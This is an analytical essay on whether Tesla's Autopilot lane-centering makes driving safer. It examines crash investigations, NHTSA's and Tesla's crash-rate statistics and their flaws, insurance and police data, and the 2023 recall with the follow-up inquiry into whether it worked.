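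At Delray Beach, steering by hand would probably have kept the driver's eyes on the road, but he might still have crashed. The truck was moving at 11 mph, or about 16 feet per second. If the car hit it about 45 feet behind the truck's front bumper, roughly where the car at Williston hit its truck, then the truck had entered the car's lane only about three seconds earlier. If a driver going 69 mph had begun to react at that moment, taken 1.5 seconds to start braking, and then braked hard, the car would still have reached the trailer at 40 mph or more. A driver watching the truck roll past the stop sign could have reacted sooner and might also have swerved.

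The Culver City crash is the weakest support for keeping cruise control and removing Autosteer, because the cruise control accelerated toward the fire truck. A driver who was steering would have had a good chance of seeing a large truck with flashing lights. But the vehicle ahead moved aside only three or four seconds before the crash, and the simulator studies of the 1990s suggest that people can also rely too much on cruise control alone.

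### Drivers without automation also crash

Drivers hit trucks and barriers long before Autopilot existed. The NTSB counted 84 crashes in five years on the ten miles of US-27A around the Williston junction, including four that killed a total of seven people. Truck drivers failed to yield at both Williston and Delray Beach, and might have caused crashes even if the cars had had no automation.

Mountain View provides an even closer comparison because other vehicles hit the same barrier. The NTSB's *Addressing Systemic Problems Related to the Timely Repair of Traffic Safety Hardware* (2019) reports that drivers had hit its crash cushion at least five times in the three years before the Tesla crash, once fatally. Eleven days before the Tesla crash, a Toyota Prius traveling at more than 75 mph flattened the cushion. The NTSB mentions no automated steering in the Prius. Because the cushion was working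 when the Prius hit it, the driver survived with a broken finger and a small tear in the lining of the aorta. Another vehicle hit the cushion about two months after the Tesla crash.

Drivers who steer for themselves can also make mistakes at a difficult junction, so the barrier crash alone is not enough to show that Autopilot made the road more dangerous. But the earlier crashes do not rule out Autosteer as a cause of this one, because the Tesla's records and the NTSB's findings show a steering error that would not have occurred without it.

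These cases are also limited as evidence because they all come from crash investigations. In its 2021 comments, the NTSB noted that the drivers in all four partial-automation crashes were distracted and not supervising properly. But an attentive driver who caught the same failure would usually have avoided a crash, leaving nothing to investigate. Even if only a small minority of Autopilot drivers were inattentive, they could account for nearly all crashes of this kind. To find out whether Autosteer causes more crashes than it prevents, researchers need to know how often comparable drivers crash with and without it.

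## Whether Autosteer reduced crashes

The best-known evidence that Autosteer prevented crashes came from NHTSA. On 19 January 2017, as it closed its inquiry into the Williston crash, the agency reported that Tesla's crash rate "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation". Mental Floss' *Tesla's Autopilot Has Reduced Car Crashes, Government Agency Finds* reports 1.3 crashes with airbag deployment per million miles before installation and 0.8 after. According to Fortune (2017), investigators analyzed Model S cars from model years 2014 to 2016 and the 2016 Model X. Musk tweeted the 40% figure on the day of the agency's report.

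NHTSA compared the crash rates of cars before and after the cars received Autosteer. It noted in a footnote that the rates "are not limited to actual Autopilot use", so the rate after installation included miles driven with Autosteer off.

A 40% fall in the crash rate is hard to attribute to Autosteer. In MIT's study of Tesla drivers, Autopilot accounted for about 35% of the miles. If those miles had been as dangerous as the rest and Autopilot had prevented every crash on them, the overall crash rate would have fallen by only about 35%.

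Automatic emergency braking and forward collision warning could explain part of any fall in crashes, according to The Drive. IIHS had found that these features reduce frontal collisions by 40%. Tesla enabled both before Autosteer, but some of the cars had already been driven without them, and NHTSA counted those miles in the period before Autosteer.

### How missing miles produced the fall

NHTSA published no crash counts or mileages with its claim. Randy Whitfield of Quality Control Systems, a data analysis firm in Maryland, asked for them in February 2017. The firm had received no decision by June, so it sued. In July, NHTSA told the firm it had refused the request because releasing the data was likely to cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". The government handed over the data in November 2018, after the court ruled against NHTSA's position.

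Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) describes the problems with Tesla's mileage data. NHTSA had asked Tesla for each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed. Tesla instead supplied the last odometer reading before installation and the first one after it, and for many cars one or both were missing. The table leaves out 135 cars with other gaps in their records.

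| Odometer readings around installation | Cars | Airbag deployments and miles before | Airbag deployments and miles after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, and identical | 5,714 | 32 in 42.0 million | 64 in 52.8 million |
| Both, but different | 8,881 | 36 in 22.7 million | 45 in 63.2 million |
| Only the one after | 14,260 | 15 in zero | 46 in 78.4 million |
| Neither | 14,791 | 3 in zero | 32 in 41.5 million |

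Across all 43,781 cars, NHTSA counted 86 airbag deployments in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer, or 1.33 per million miles, and 192 in 235.9 million miles after, or 0.81 per million. But 18 of the 86 earlier deployments came from cars for which NHTSA had counted no earlier miles, so they raised the "before" rate without adding any miles to the total.

Without the two groups that had no earlier miles, the rate fell by only 11%, from 1.05 airbag deployments per million miles before installation to 0.94 after. That calculation still omits about 59 million miles that the 8,881 cars with different odometer readings drove between those readings, which NHTSA counted in neither period. Splitting these miles evenly between the two periods gives 0.72 before and 0.75 after, so the fall disappears. An even split is only a guess, but Quality Control Systems Corp. found that the uncounted miles were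 concentrated in cars with the fewest recorded miles before installation, which suggests that NHTSA mainly undercounted the earlier driving.

### Why the 59% rise doesn't prove harm

The 5,714 cars with identical readings require no guesswork. Their rate rose 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 deployments per million miles.

Autocar's *Tesla Autosteer ability to reduce accidents challenged by report* quotes Tesla's objection that the firm had dismissed the data from all but 5,714 cars, which accounted for about 0.5% of the miles Teslas had traveled by 2019. This is a fair reason not to generalize from the firm's result, but those cars supplied 65% of the pre-Autosteer miles in NHTSA's count, so Tesla could hardly dismiss them and still rely on the 40% figure.

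The rise is also uncertain because it is based on 96 airbag deployments. If they were independent events, a 95% confidence interval runs from a rise of about 4% to one of about 140%. Among the 8,881 cars with different readings, the rate fell by about 30% when their uncounted miles were split evenly. The way Tesla logged a car's mileage can't have changed Autosteer's effect on safety, so the groups must have differed in some other way, or the records are wrong.

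The choice of cars may also have made Autosteer look worse than it was. NHTSA's data covered only cars that eventually had Autopilot. A car wrecked beyond repair in early 2015 never received Autosteer, so its crash is missing from the count before Autosteer, while a similar crash in 2016 would be included in the count after it. Of the 86 cars with an airbag deployment before Autosteer, 83 were later driven with it installed. The firm called this remarkable, and it is what one would expect if the written-off cars had dropped out of the data.

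Quality Control Systems Corp. did not claim to have shown that Autosteer causes crashes. In its statistical model, cars that had been driven farther were less likely to have had an airbag deployment, which makes little sense and may mean that even the complete records are unreliable. The company suggested that NHTSA should have used the same car models without Autopilot as a control group. By May 2018, NHTSA was calling its assessment "cursory".

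### Tesla's miles per crash

Tesla began publishing quarterly crash figures in 2018. Unlike NHTSA's comparison, these separate driving with Autopilot on from driving with it off. Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Safety Report* (2025) lists one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in that quarter, one per 993,000 miles without it, and one per 702,000 miles for all US drivers in 2023. By this measure, Teslas using Autopilot appear about six times as safe as Teslas without it and nine times as safe as the average US car. However, InsideEVs reported that the number of miles per crash with Autopilot had fallen for three quarters in a row.

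The comparison with the average car is the weaker of the two. Tesla counts a crash only if an airbag or another active restraint, such as a seat-belt tensioner, deploys. Electrek (2025) notes that this excludes minor bumps. Teslas are also much newer than the average car, and most of their owners are in age groups that crash less.

Comparing Teslas only with other Teslas removes most of these differences, but the result depends on the baseline. Until early 2021, the company reported separate crash rates for driving without Autopilot but with active safety features, such as emergency braking, and for driving with neither. The first is a much better baseline for judging Autosteer. In the first quarter of 2021, Teslas had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot, 48.8 with only the safety features, and 102.2 with neither.

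Tesla then merged the last two categories and, in January 2023, revised its earlier figures to match. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) found that the merged rate for that quarter was 101.6, almost the same as the old rate for cars with no safety features running. The revision lowered Autopilot's crash rate from about half the comparison rate to about a fifth.

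The merged rate could be a true average only if drivers had the safety features off for nearly all driving without Autopilot. That is implausible, because emergency braking turns on automatically at the start of every drive. In 8 of the 11 quarters Goodall could check, the merged rate was higher than both of the rates it replaced, which is impossible for an average. Tesla said it had removed duplicates and events that didn't meet its crash definition. Goodall thought Tesla might also have left out some data or sorted crashes by a rule it hadn't explained, but he couldn't tell which.

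### Adjusting for the kind of road

The better baseline still favors Autopilot, because drivers use it mostly on freeways, where crashes are rarer. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, estimated how much of Autopilot's advantage this explained. In the MIT study, 93% of miles with Autopilot and 30% of miles without it were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, which he treated as freeways. He took crash rates from a study that filmed 3,500 US drivers and found 776 crashes per 100 million miles off freeways and 386 on them, a ratio of 2.01.

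The first quarter of 2021 shows how the adjustment works. If *f* is Autopilot's crash rate on freeways, its rate elsewhere is 2.01*f*, and the two have to average out to the rate Tesla reported:

0.93*f* + 0.07 × 2.01*f* = 23.9, so *f* ≈ 22.3

For driving with the safety features alone:

0.30*f* + 0.70 × 2.01*f* = 48.8, so *f* ≈ 28.6

On the same kind of road, Autopilot's crash rate was 22% lower, compared with 51% lower in the raw figures. Over all 11 quarters from July 2018 to March 2021, adjusting for road type reduced Autopilot's advantage from 43% to 10%. In two of those quarters, Autopilot's adjusted rate was slightly higher.

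Autopilot's remaining 10% advantage depends heavily on the ratio of 2.01. It disappears at a ratio of about 2.3. Cicchino notes that interstates carried 26% of US miles in 2021 but had 10% of crashes, which implies a ratio of about 3.2. At that ratio, Autopilot's crash rate would be 24% higher than the alternative. But in the filmed study, crashes severe enough to deploy an airbag were about as common per mile on freeways as elsewhere, and with a ratio of 1 the full 43% advantage would remain. That ratio comes from only about nine crashes, so it deserves little weight. Still, Tesla's definition of a crash falls somewhere between an airbag deployment and an ordinary police report, and nobody outside the company knows exactly where.

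Goodall also found that adjusting for the age of Tesla owners raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. This adjustment matters when comparing Tesla drivers with the general public, but it has little effect on comparisons between Teslas with and without Autopilot, unless older and younger owners use the system differently.

His method also cannot correct for when people choose to use Autopilot. Drivers often switch it off to change lanes or leave a freeway, which are riskier than cruising, and may avoid it in rain or snow. These choices make Autopilot's miles safer than other miles on the same road.

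### Insurance claims and police reports

Insurers and police don't usually know whether a system was on, but their records are independent of the carmaker. Researchers can also use them to compare cars with emergency braking alone, cars that add adaptive cruise control, and cars that add both adaptive cruise control and lane centering. This comparison is close to what critics need to test their claim that combining features encourages overreliance.

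The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which works with IIHS, made such comparisons in 2021. IIHS reports that Nissan Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Neither adaptive cruise control nor Nissan's combined system, ProPILOT Assist, was associated with a further reduction. In BMWs, these claims were 13% lower with emergency braking and 25% lower when the car also had adaptive cruise control, though those cars also had a better braking system. Adding lane centering made no significant difference.

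HLDI's 2018 findings were more favorable to Tesla. According to Quality Control Systems Corp., Model S cars with Autopilot enabled had 13% fewer claims for damage to the Tesla itself, but there was no significant effect on claims for injuries or damage to others. This is not quite what we would expect if Autopilot prevented collisions, since fewer rear-end crashes should also mean less damage to the cars in front.

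Many insurance claims come from low-speed crashes in places like parking lots, where combined systems are irrelevant. Cicchino therefore used police reports from 17 states and looked only at freeway crashes that these systems might prevent. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 26% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than Rogues with emergency braking alone. Rogues with adaptive cruise control but no lane centering had 10% fewer, a difference that chance could easily explain. Dividing one result by the other suggests that lane centering was associated with a further reduction of about 18%.

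She then checked roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers seldom use these systems. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 43% fewer rear-end crashes there than Rogues without it, a bigger difference than on the freeways. They also drifted out of their lane less often on both kinds of road, especially in the dark. ProPILOT Assist can't prevent crashes when it is off, so the cars or their owners probably differed in other ways. Better headlights are one possible explanation, because Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have them.

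Cicchino compared the rates of lane-departure crashes in BMWs with the combined system and BMWs with only lane-keeping assistance. The rate was 11% lower with the combined system, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 32% lower to 17% higher. She also cites a study that found no meaningful difference in crash risk between General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise.

These results don't rule out a real effect in either direction. In the Volvo trial, drivers used Pilot Assist for an average of 8% to 20% of their freeway miles, depending on the software. If BMW drivers used their system for 10% of those miles, and it halved the crash rate while it was on, their overall rate would fall by 5%. If it doubled the crash rate, the overall rate would rise by 10%. Cicchino's interval includes both changes. The studies count against the claim that lane centering brings a large safety benefit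 across the fleet, but they also offer critics no evidence of a large increase in crashes.

### Tesla's newer figures and the Reuters investigation

In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, began telling investors that its cars were ten times as safe with FSD (Supervised), the larger package that also handles city streets and turns. Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review Tesla's method, and ten said the statistics amounted to misleading marketing (Carrier Management, 2026).

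Their main finding was that Tesla counted airbag deployments in its own cars but compared them with federal data on crashes after which a vehicle was towed, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. The federal data also included airbag deployments. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, compared airbag deployments in both groups, Tesla's tenfold advantage fell to about threefold.

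Benedetti did not think even the threefold figure measured FSD's safety. The average Tesla was 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle 12.8, so many of the other cars lacked emergency braking and blind-spot warnings. Tesla also attributed a crash to the system only if it was on at impact or had switched off within the previous five seconds, whereas NHTSA requires carmakers to report crashes up to 30 seconds after the system switches off. A driver who takes over late in a dangerous situation might well crash more than five seconds later.

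The tenfold figure combined FSD with Autopilot. In November 2025 Tesla limited the data to FSD and lowered its claim to seven times as safe, but kept the mismatched crash definitions. Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* that the company also presented its safety figures to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands.

Tesla has, however, resumed publishing a more useful baseline, the collision rate for Teslas driven by hand with active safety features. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) lists one major collision per 2.2 million miles for these cars, one per 855,000 for Teslas driven by hand without those features, and one per 660,000 for US drivers overall. A sevenfold advantage over US drivers would put FSD at about 4.6 million miles per major collision, roughly twice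 the distance for a hand-driven Tesla with active safety features. Most of the sevenfold advantage therefore doesn't come from FSD, and differences in where people use it could account for some of the rest.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a critic's newsletter, has the latest figures. It counts 950 Tesla crashes with airbag deployment in the driver-assistance reports that NHTSA received for January to September 2026. Crashes had risen 160% in a year on highways and 186% on other roads, which Motorhead says was faster than the growth in miles. Over roughly the same time, the share of FSD miles driven off the highway grew from 36% to 42%, so some increase in the crash rate was to be expected.

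These counts also partly support Tesla against its critics. Roads other than highways accounted for 44% of the airbag crashes and 42% of the FSD miles, so the crash rate was about the same on highways and other roads. If that held for Autopilot too, Goodall's adjustment would be too large. But the crash counts may include cars using Autopilot, and drivers probably choose the easier city streets for FSD.

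### What data would settle the question

Since 2021 NHTSA has required carmakers to report serious crashes involving Level 2 systems, but not how far people drive with the systems on. In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked the agency to require carmakers to report mileage, road type, operating conditions and crash severity, in a letter published by Markey's office (2026). They also pointed out that Tesla learns of crashes through the car's data connection, so it may miss crashes severe enough to destroy the equipment that sends the data.

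Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who work for the driverless taxi company Waymo, built a fairer baseline. They used police reports and traffic data from four states to calculate human drivers' crash rates separately for freeways and surface streets, by severity and type of crash. A study of Autosteer could use the same breakdown.

Tesla has never published separate crash figures for driving on cruise control alone. All its figures combine that with driving by hand, so they can't show what Autosteer adds to cruise control. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the same drivers on the same freeways in similar traffic and weather, with cruise control alone and with both functions on, and count every crash within 30 seconds of either function being switched off.

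Such a study would have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in crash rates, researchers need about 1,400 crashes in each group. At Autopilot's average rate in Tesla's early reports, about 26 crashes per 100 million miles, they would need about 5.5 billion miles of driving with each arrangement. Academic field trials will never cover anywhere near that many miles, but in early 2026 Tesla's customers were driving that far on FSD about every nine months.

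Drivers would still be choosing when to switch Autosteer on, which makes its effect on crashes hard to isolate. Tesla could have avoided this problem in October 2015 by sending the update to a random half of its owners first and comparing their crashes with those of owners still waiting. With at most 60,000 cars, detecting a 10% difference would have taken years, but a 40% fall in crashes that deployed airbags would have been detectable within months.

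## The US defect investigation and the recall of December 2023

NHTSA found fault with Autopilot although the agency had no reliable crash rate for it. Starting in August 2021, its investigators reviewed hundreds of crashes to determine what the driver could have seen, whether the driver reacted, and what the car had required the driver to do beforehand. They also tested other carmakers' combined driver-assistance systems. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, though it did not accept the agency's analysis.

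NHTSA had judged the system differently when it closed its Williston inquiry in 2017. It said it had found no incident in which Autopilot or the emergency braking failed to perform as designed, and that the driver had to pay full attention. In the later investigation, it examined whether the design itself made it harder for drivers to pay attention.

### Crashes into parked emergency vehicles

On 13 August 2021 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE21-020, because Teslas on Autopilot had repeatedly hit emergency vehicles that had stopped to deal with an earlier collision. The agency counted eleven such crashes since January 2018, including the one in Culver City. Investigators later added six and dropped one, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022).

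All 16 crashes happened on controlled-access highways, where Tesla intended drivers to use Autosteer, so restricting the system by road type would not have prevented them. In the crashes with video, drivers could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds before impact. Most of the cars gave a collision warning just before impact, and about half braked automatically. Autopilot disengaged, on average, less than a second before impact.

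NHTSA had more detailed records for eleven of the crashes. None of these drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, yet every car had detected hands on the wheel. Only two of the drivers had received a warning to pay attention in the last five minutes, so most of them seem to have been meeting the car's requirements. The Culver City driver, whose hands the car had not detected for more than three and a half minutes, was evidently not among the eleven.

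### Hands on the wheel in 37 of 43 crashes

NHTSA found a similar result in a wider review of 191 crashes of various kinds. It set aside 85, either because something else, such as another vehicle, had caused them or because it had too little information. In about half of the remaining 106, the driver failed to intervene when needed or intervened ineffectively. Detailed logs existed for 43 of the 106, and in 37 of those (86%), the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second before the crash.

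The last second before a crash is a poor time to measure this, because a driver who looks up in alarm will probably grab the wheel. The crashes at emergency scenes are better evidence, because those cars had given hardly any warnings in the preceding minutes. The drivers must have been applying enough force to the wheel to register on the torque sensor for some time without noticing a fire truck or a police car in front of them.

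Even so, holding the wheel may reduce the risk of a crash. Suppose drivers keep their hands on the wheel for 95% of their time on Autopilot. Hands-off driving would then account for 5% of the time but 14% of the crashes (6 of 43), making it about three times as dangerous per minute. NHTSA didn't publish how often drivers hold the wheel in ordinary Autopilot use, so outsiders can't calculate the real ratio. But in the other 37 crashes, drivers had their hands on the wheel in the last second, so a system that required this at every moment would have had no reason to warn them then.

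On 8 June 2022 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002. It said that a driver's misuse of a car "does not necessarily preclude a system defect", particularly if the car's design makes the misuse foreseeable. This was a change from 2020, when NHTSA had stressed the driver's responsibility in a letter to the NTSB.

That August, NHTSA (2022) asked Tesla for the evidence behind how long a driver could let go of the wheel before the first warning and how long the car then waited before the next. It also asked about the cabin camera, which Tesla was by then using in some cars to warn inattentive drivers, although it had once rejected eye tracking.

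### What the 956 crashes showed

NHTSA closed the engineering analysis on 25 April 2024. By then it had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been on, whether or not it caused them. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) shows that investigators set aside 489 of these crashes. Another vehicle was at fault in 165, the evidence was inconclusive in 131, 81 were unrelated or did not involve full use of Autopilot, 75 involved the test version of FSD, and 37 were classed as "other".

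The remaining 467 crashes fell into three groups. The last column shows the crashes that NHTSA had found by spring 2024 in cars that already had the recall software.

| | Crashes reviewed | Fatal crashes | Crashes after the recall fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 | 9 |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 | 6 |
| Driver's steering switched off Autosteer but not cruise control | 111 | 0 | 5 |

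The evidence of overreliance comes mainly from the frontal crashes. For 109 of them, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have had the hazard in view. The estimate was at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and more than ten in 19 of those. At 70 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 110 metres to stop, a distance the car covers in 3.5 seconds at full speed. Five seconds is enough to avoid the crash, provided the driver recognizes the hazard promptly. A stopped truck can look much like a moving one from a distance, so some of these drivers had less time than the figures suggest.

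The hazard was visible for two to five seconds in 42 crashes and for less than two seconds in eight crashes. NHTSA argued that an attentive driver could still have made these crashes less severe.

Investigators could also determine how drivers responded in 135 crashes. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and in 78% the driver steered that late or not at all. Like the NTSB's cases, these percentages cover only drivers who crashed. NHTSA gave no equivalent figures for people driving by hand, who also sometimes crash without braking.

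Drivers reacted late or not at all in cars with every version of Tesla's hardware. NHTSA could in principle have compared the crash rates of cars with and without a cabin camera, which would have been a fairly direct test of whether weak monitoring was to blame, but it published no such comparison.

### The crash-reporting order and its gaps

NHTSA received reports of 510 of the 956 crashes through the Standing General Order, its crash-reporting order for Level 2 systems. The agency issued the order in June 2021, six weeks before it opened the Autopilot investigation. The order gave investigators far more cases than they could have collected from complaints and news stories, but its data are a poor basis for comparing carmakers.

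Tesla learns of many crashes through its cars' data connection, whereas most of the other companies NHTSA questioned wait for customers to tell them. Tesla may report more crashes partly because it hears about more. However, the connection needs a phone signal and mainly picks up crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. Airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that the connection had missed.

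The agency did not think the data connection fully explained why the pattern of crash reports differed between Tesla and its rivals. But it avoided ranking the companies by the number of reports, and also relied on what had happened in each crash. Tesla also appeared to have submitted some reports late, and in August 2025 NHTSA (2025) opened an audit to find out why. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

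### When the driver switches off half of the system

Before these findings, the evidence for mode confusion came mostly from surveys and reasoning about the controls. The 111 crashes in which the driver's steering canceled Autosteer are the best evidence that mode confusion also causes cars to leave the road. NHTSA examined 55 of them in detail. The driver had turned the wheel hard enough, or often enough, to switch off Autosteer, apparently without meaning to or noticing. Cruise control stayed on, so the car held its speed while drifting out of its lane. In 43 of the 55, the crash came less than five seconds later.

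Investigators could not know what these drivers believed. Some may have jerked the wheel deliberately and lost control, or nodded off and leaned on it. NHTSA attributed the crashes to the driver's disengagement together with the design. The 55 crashes resulted in one recorded injury, while the 143 frontal crashes that NHTSA studied in the same detail resulted in 49 injuries and ten deaths.

This kind of crash depends on the combination of features more directly than any other in the investigation, because Autopilot could stop steering but keep controlling the car's speed without the driver noticing. A driver using only cruise control would already be steering. A driver using only lane centering could lose automatic steering, but would still be working the pedals and would probably slow down.

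### An industry outlier

Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched Autosteer off, which NHTSA said could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. Combined systems don't have to work this way. In the other cars NHTSA tested, lane centering paused when the driver steered and then resumed by itself. IIHS groups General Motors with Tesla on this point, but NHTSA was more concerned with whether lane centering resumes by itself.

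NHTSA had written to twelve other carmakers in 2021. It compared their systems with Tesla's by how firmly they controlled the car, where they worked, what they could detect, how they monitored the driver, how easily they switched on and what they were called. Other companies tended to use words like "assist" or "team", while the name Autopilot suggested that the driver was not in control. NHTSA concluded that Tesla was "an industry outlier" for "mismatching a weak driver engagement system with Autopilot's permissive operating capabilities".

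NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) explains that Autopilot was easy to switch on and took firm control of the car, which gave drivers more confidence in it, but its checks did too little to keep them attentive. Because the criticism is of this mismatch, a wheel sensor might be good enough for a car whose lane centering is weak and repeatedly returns steering to the driver. Tesla could have corrected the mismatch by monitoring drivers better or by making the system less capable and harder to use.

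NHTSA's published account doesn't name the rival systems or give any measurements or scores, so outsiders can't check how much Autopilot differed from them. Every system in the comparison combined steering with speed control, and NHTSA did not compare Autopilot with cruise control alone. Its findings therefore support the view that weak monitoring was at fault, but the investigation could not have shown that combining the functions was a mistake.

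### A recall without agreement

NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in a series of meetings that began on 16 October 2023. Tesla decided on 5 December to carry out a recall and filed the paperwork a week later, as recall 23V-838. The recall covered all 2,031,220 cars in the US with Autosteer.

In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla described the defect cautiously, saying that the "prominence and scope" of Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent driver misuse when the feature was on. Tesla estimated that 100% of the cars had this defect and left the cause blank. It said it was acting "in the interest of resolving" the investigation while "not concurring with the agency's analysis", but did not say which parts it disputed. Tesla also put the emphasis on the driver in the title of its page for owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver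 Misuse of Autosteer*.

When NHTSA closed the case, it wrote that its analysis aligned with "Tesla's conclusion", which overstates their agreement. Both accepted that the controls might be insufficient, but Tesla had not endorsed NHTSA's crash analysis or its comparison with other carmakers. Because Tesla recalled the cars voluntarily, NHTSA never had to defend the analysis or the comparison against a serious challenge.

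### What the recall changed

Tesla began sending out the new software in December 2023. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) divides the remedy into five parts, the simplest of which was a more visible warning. In the Model 3 and Model Y, Tesla enlarged the text and moved it higher on the center screen, nearer the driver's line of sight. These changes made drivers more likely to see the message but did not make it appear sooner.

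The software also monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, which is when the Delray Beach driver crashed. Tesla later changed how sensitive this check was and how long it lasted, and NHTSA said it would look into the change.

Another part of the remedy made the car monitor drivers' attention more strictly as it approached traffic controls away from highways. Tesla described this more broadly, as extra checks whenever drivers used Autosteer outside controlled-access highways. In the same filing, Tesla said it had designed Autosteer for controlled-access highways, yet the remedy still let people use it elsewhere. The NTSB had asked for a restriction on such use in 2017. In July 2023, a Model Y on a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. The fatal crash closely resembled those at Williston and Delray Beach.

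Drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings could now lose Autopilot for a week. According to NHTSA, a driver got a strike for letting the warnings escalate or for needing them too often. Three strikes shut Autopilot off, and three or five of these shutdowns, depending on whether the cabin camera was available, led to the suspension. A suspension therefore took at least nine or 15 strikes. The penalty might deter people who habitually ignore warnings, but it would not affect a driver who kept a hand on the wheel and triggered no warnings, as most drivers in the emergency-vehicle crashes had done.

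In its filing, Tesla called this a suspension "from Autosteer use" and did not mention drivers losing cruise control. If suspended drivers kept cruise control, the recall separated the two functions, but only for the worst offenders and for one week.

### One pull instead of two

The remaining change addressed mode confusion. Owners could choose to start Autopilot with one pull of the lever instead of two. With this option on, turning the wheel hard enough to cancel Autosteer also canceled cruise control. The car then slowed noticeably, which was meant to tell the driver to take over.

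This ties the two functions more closely, since they start and stop together. It should also reduce confusion, because the driver can no longer accidentally switch from both functions to cruise control alone. Drivers are more likely to notice the car slowing down than an icon changing color. Someone who objects to combined systems because drivers misunderstand which functions are on could reasonably welcome the change.

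Critics who worry that drivers stop watching the road have less reason to welcome single-pull activation. If one pull starts both cruise control and Autosteer, a driver who wants only cruise control presumably has to change the settings first, and many will let the car steer instead. Drivers also have another reason not to steer by hand, because a firm correction now switches off both functions. NHTSA had already complained that Autopilot's resistance to manual steering discouraged drivers from steering. Tesla could have addressed both this problem and the confusion by letting Autosteer pause and resume, as rival systems did.

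The option was off by default in cars that received the recall software after delivery. NHTSA found that drivers could turn it on or off at will, even while driving. So most of the confusion the change was supposed to prevent could continue unless owners found the setting and turned it on.

### The inquiry into the remedy

On the day NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened another, RQ24-009, to find out whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes in cars with the new software and concerns raised by preliminary tests. It also notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse that part. Tesla had also released separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turn lanes, and NHTSA wanted to know why Tesla had left these out of the recall.

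The crashes are the weakest of these grounds. There were 20 in the four and a half months after the recall began, none with a recorded injury. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types from August 2022 to August 2023, or about 17 a month, compared with between four and five a month after the recall. The lower rate isn't good evidence that the recall worked, because the later count was preliminary and covered only cars that had already received the software. The five new crashes in which drivers canceled Autosteer aren't evidence against one-pull activation either, because NHTSA didn't say whether any of those drivers had turned that option on.

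Engineers at NHTSA's research center covered the cabin camera of a car with the recall software and found no difference in when its warnings began, compared with a car without the software. Fortune (2024) reported that investigators could find no difference between the warnings before and after the recall, but it didn't mention that the camera was covered, which made the result sound broader than it was. The recall may have improved the warnings in cars whose camera had a clear view of the driver. But some Teslas have no cabin camera, and a driver can cover the lens, so a remedy that depends on the camera would not always work.

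Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies automated driving safety, told Fortune that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy". The optional setting supports that view. The week-long suspension and the closer checks after drivers switch the system on went further than a bigger font, but it is hard to say how much they achieved without tests on drivers. In May 2024 NHTSA asked Tesla whether it had done such tests. It also asked for the miles driven each week with and without the new software and the number of warnings, strikes and suspensions.

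Those figures could show whether the remedy changed how people drove, but none of them are public. Tesla sent its first answers on 1 July 2024 and requested confidentiality for all of them, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024). NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024) records that in August the agency gave Tesla more time to answer the questions about the design of the remedy, because Tesla had to adapt its files to a new upload system. NHTSA granted a further extension later that month.

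NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) states that 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8%, had received the software update by January 2026. This figure doesn't show how many owners use the one-pull option.

NHTSA does not appear to have closed RQ24-009 or demanded a stronger remedy by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening the case. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that the agency closed its investigation into the remote driving feature in April, a month after upgrading a separate one into FSD. In July NHTSA also closed an investigation into Teslas that braked for no apparent reason, but noted that ending an investigation is not a finding that no defect exists. Closing RQ24-009 might therefore not settle whether the Autopilot remedy was adequate.

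## Super Cruise and BlueCruise, which watch the driver's eyes

NHTSA faulted Tesla for pairing capable automatic steering with weak checks on the driver. Like Autopilot, General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise combine automatic steering with adaptive cruise control, but they use a camera to check that the driver is looking at the road. If weak monitoring causes overreliance, drivers of these cars should show less of it.

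Comparing Super Cruise and BlueCruise with Autopilot can't isolate the effect of the camera that watches the driver's eyes, because both systems also let drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads. The camera might make drivers more attentive while hands-free driving makes them less so, and the comparison would show only the net effect.

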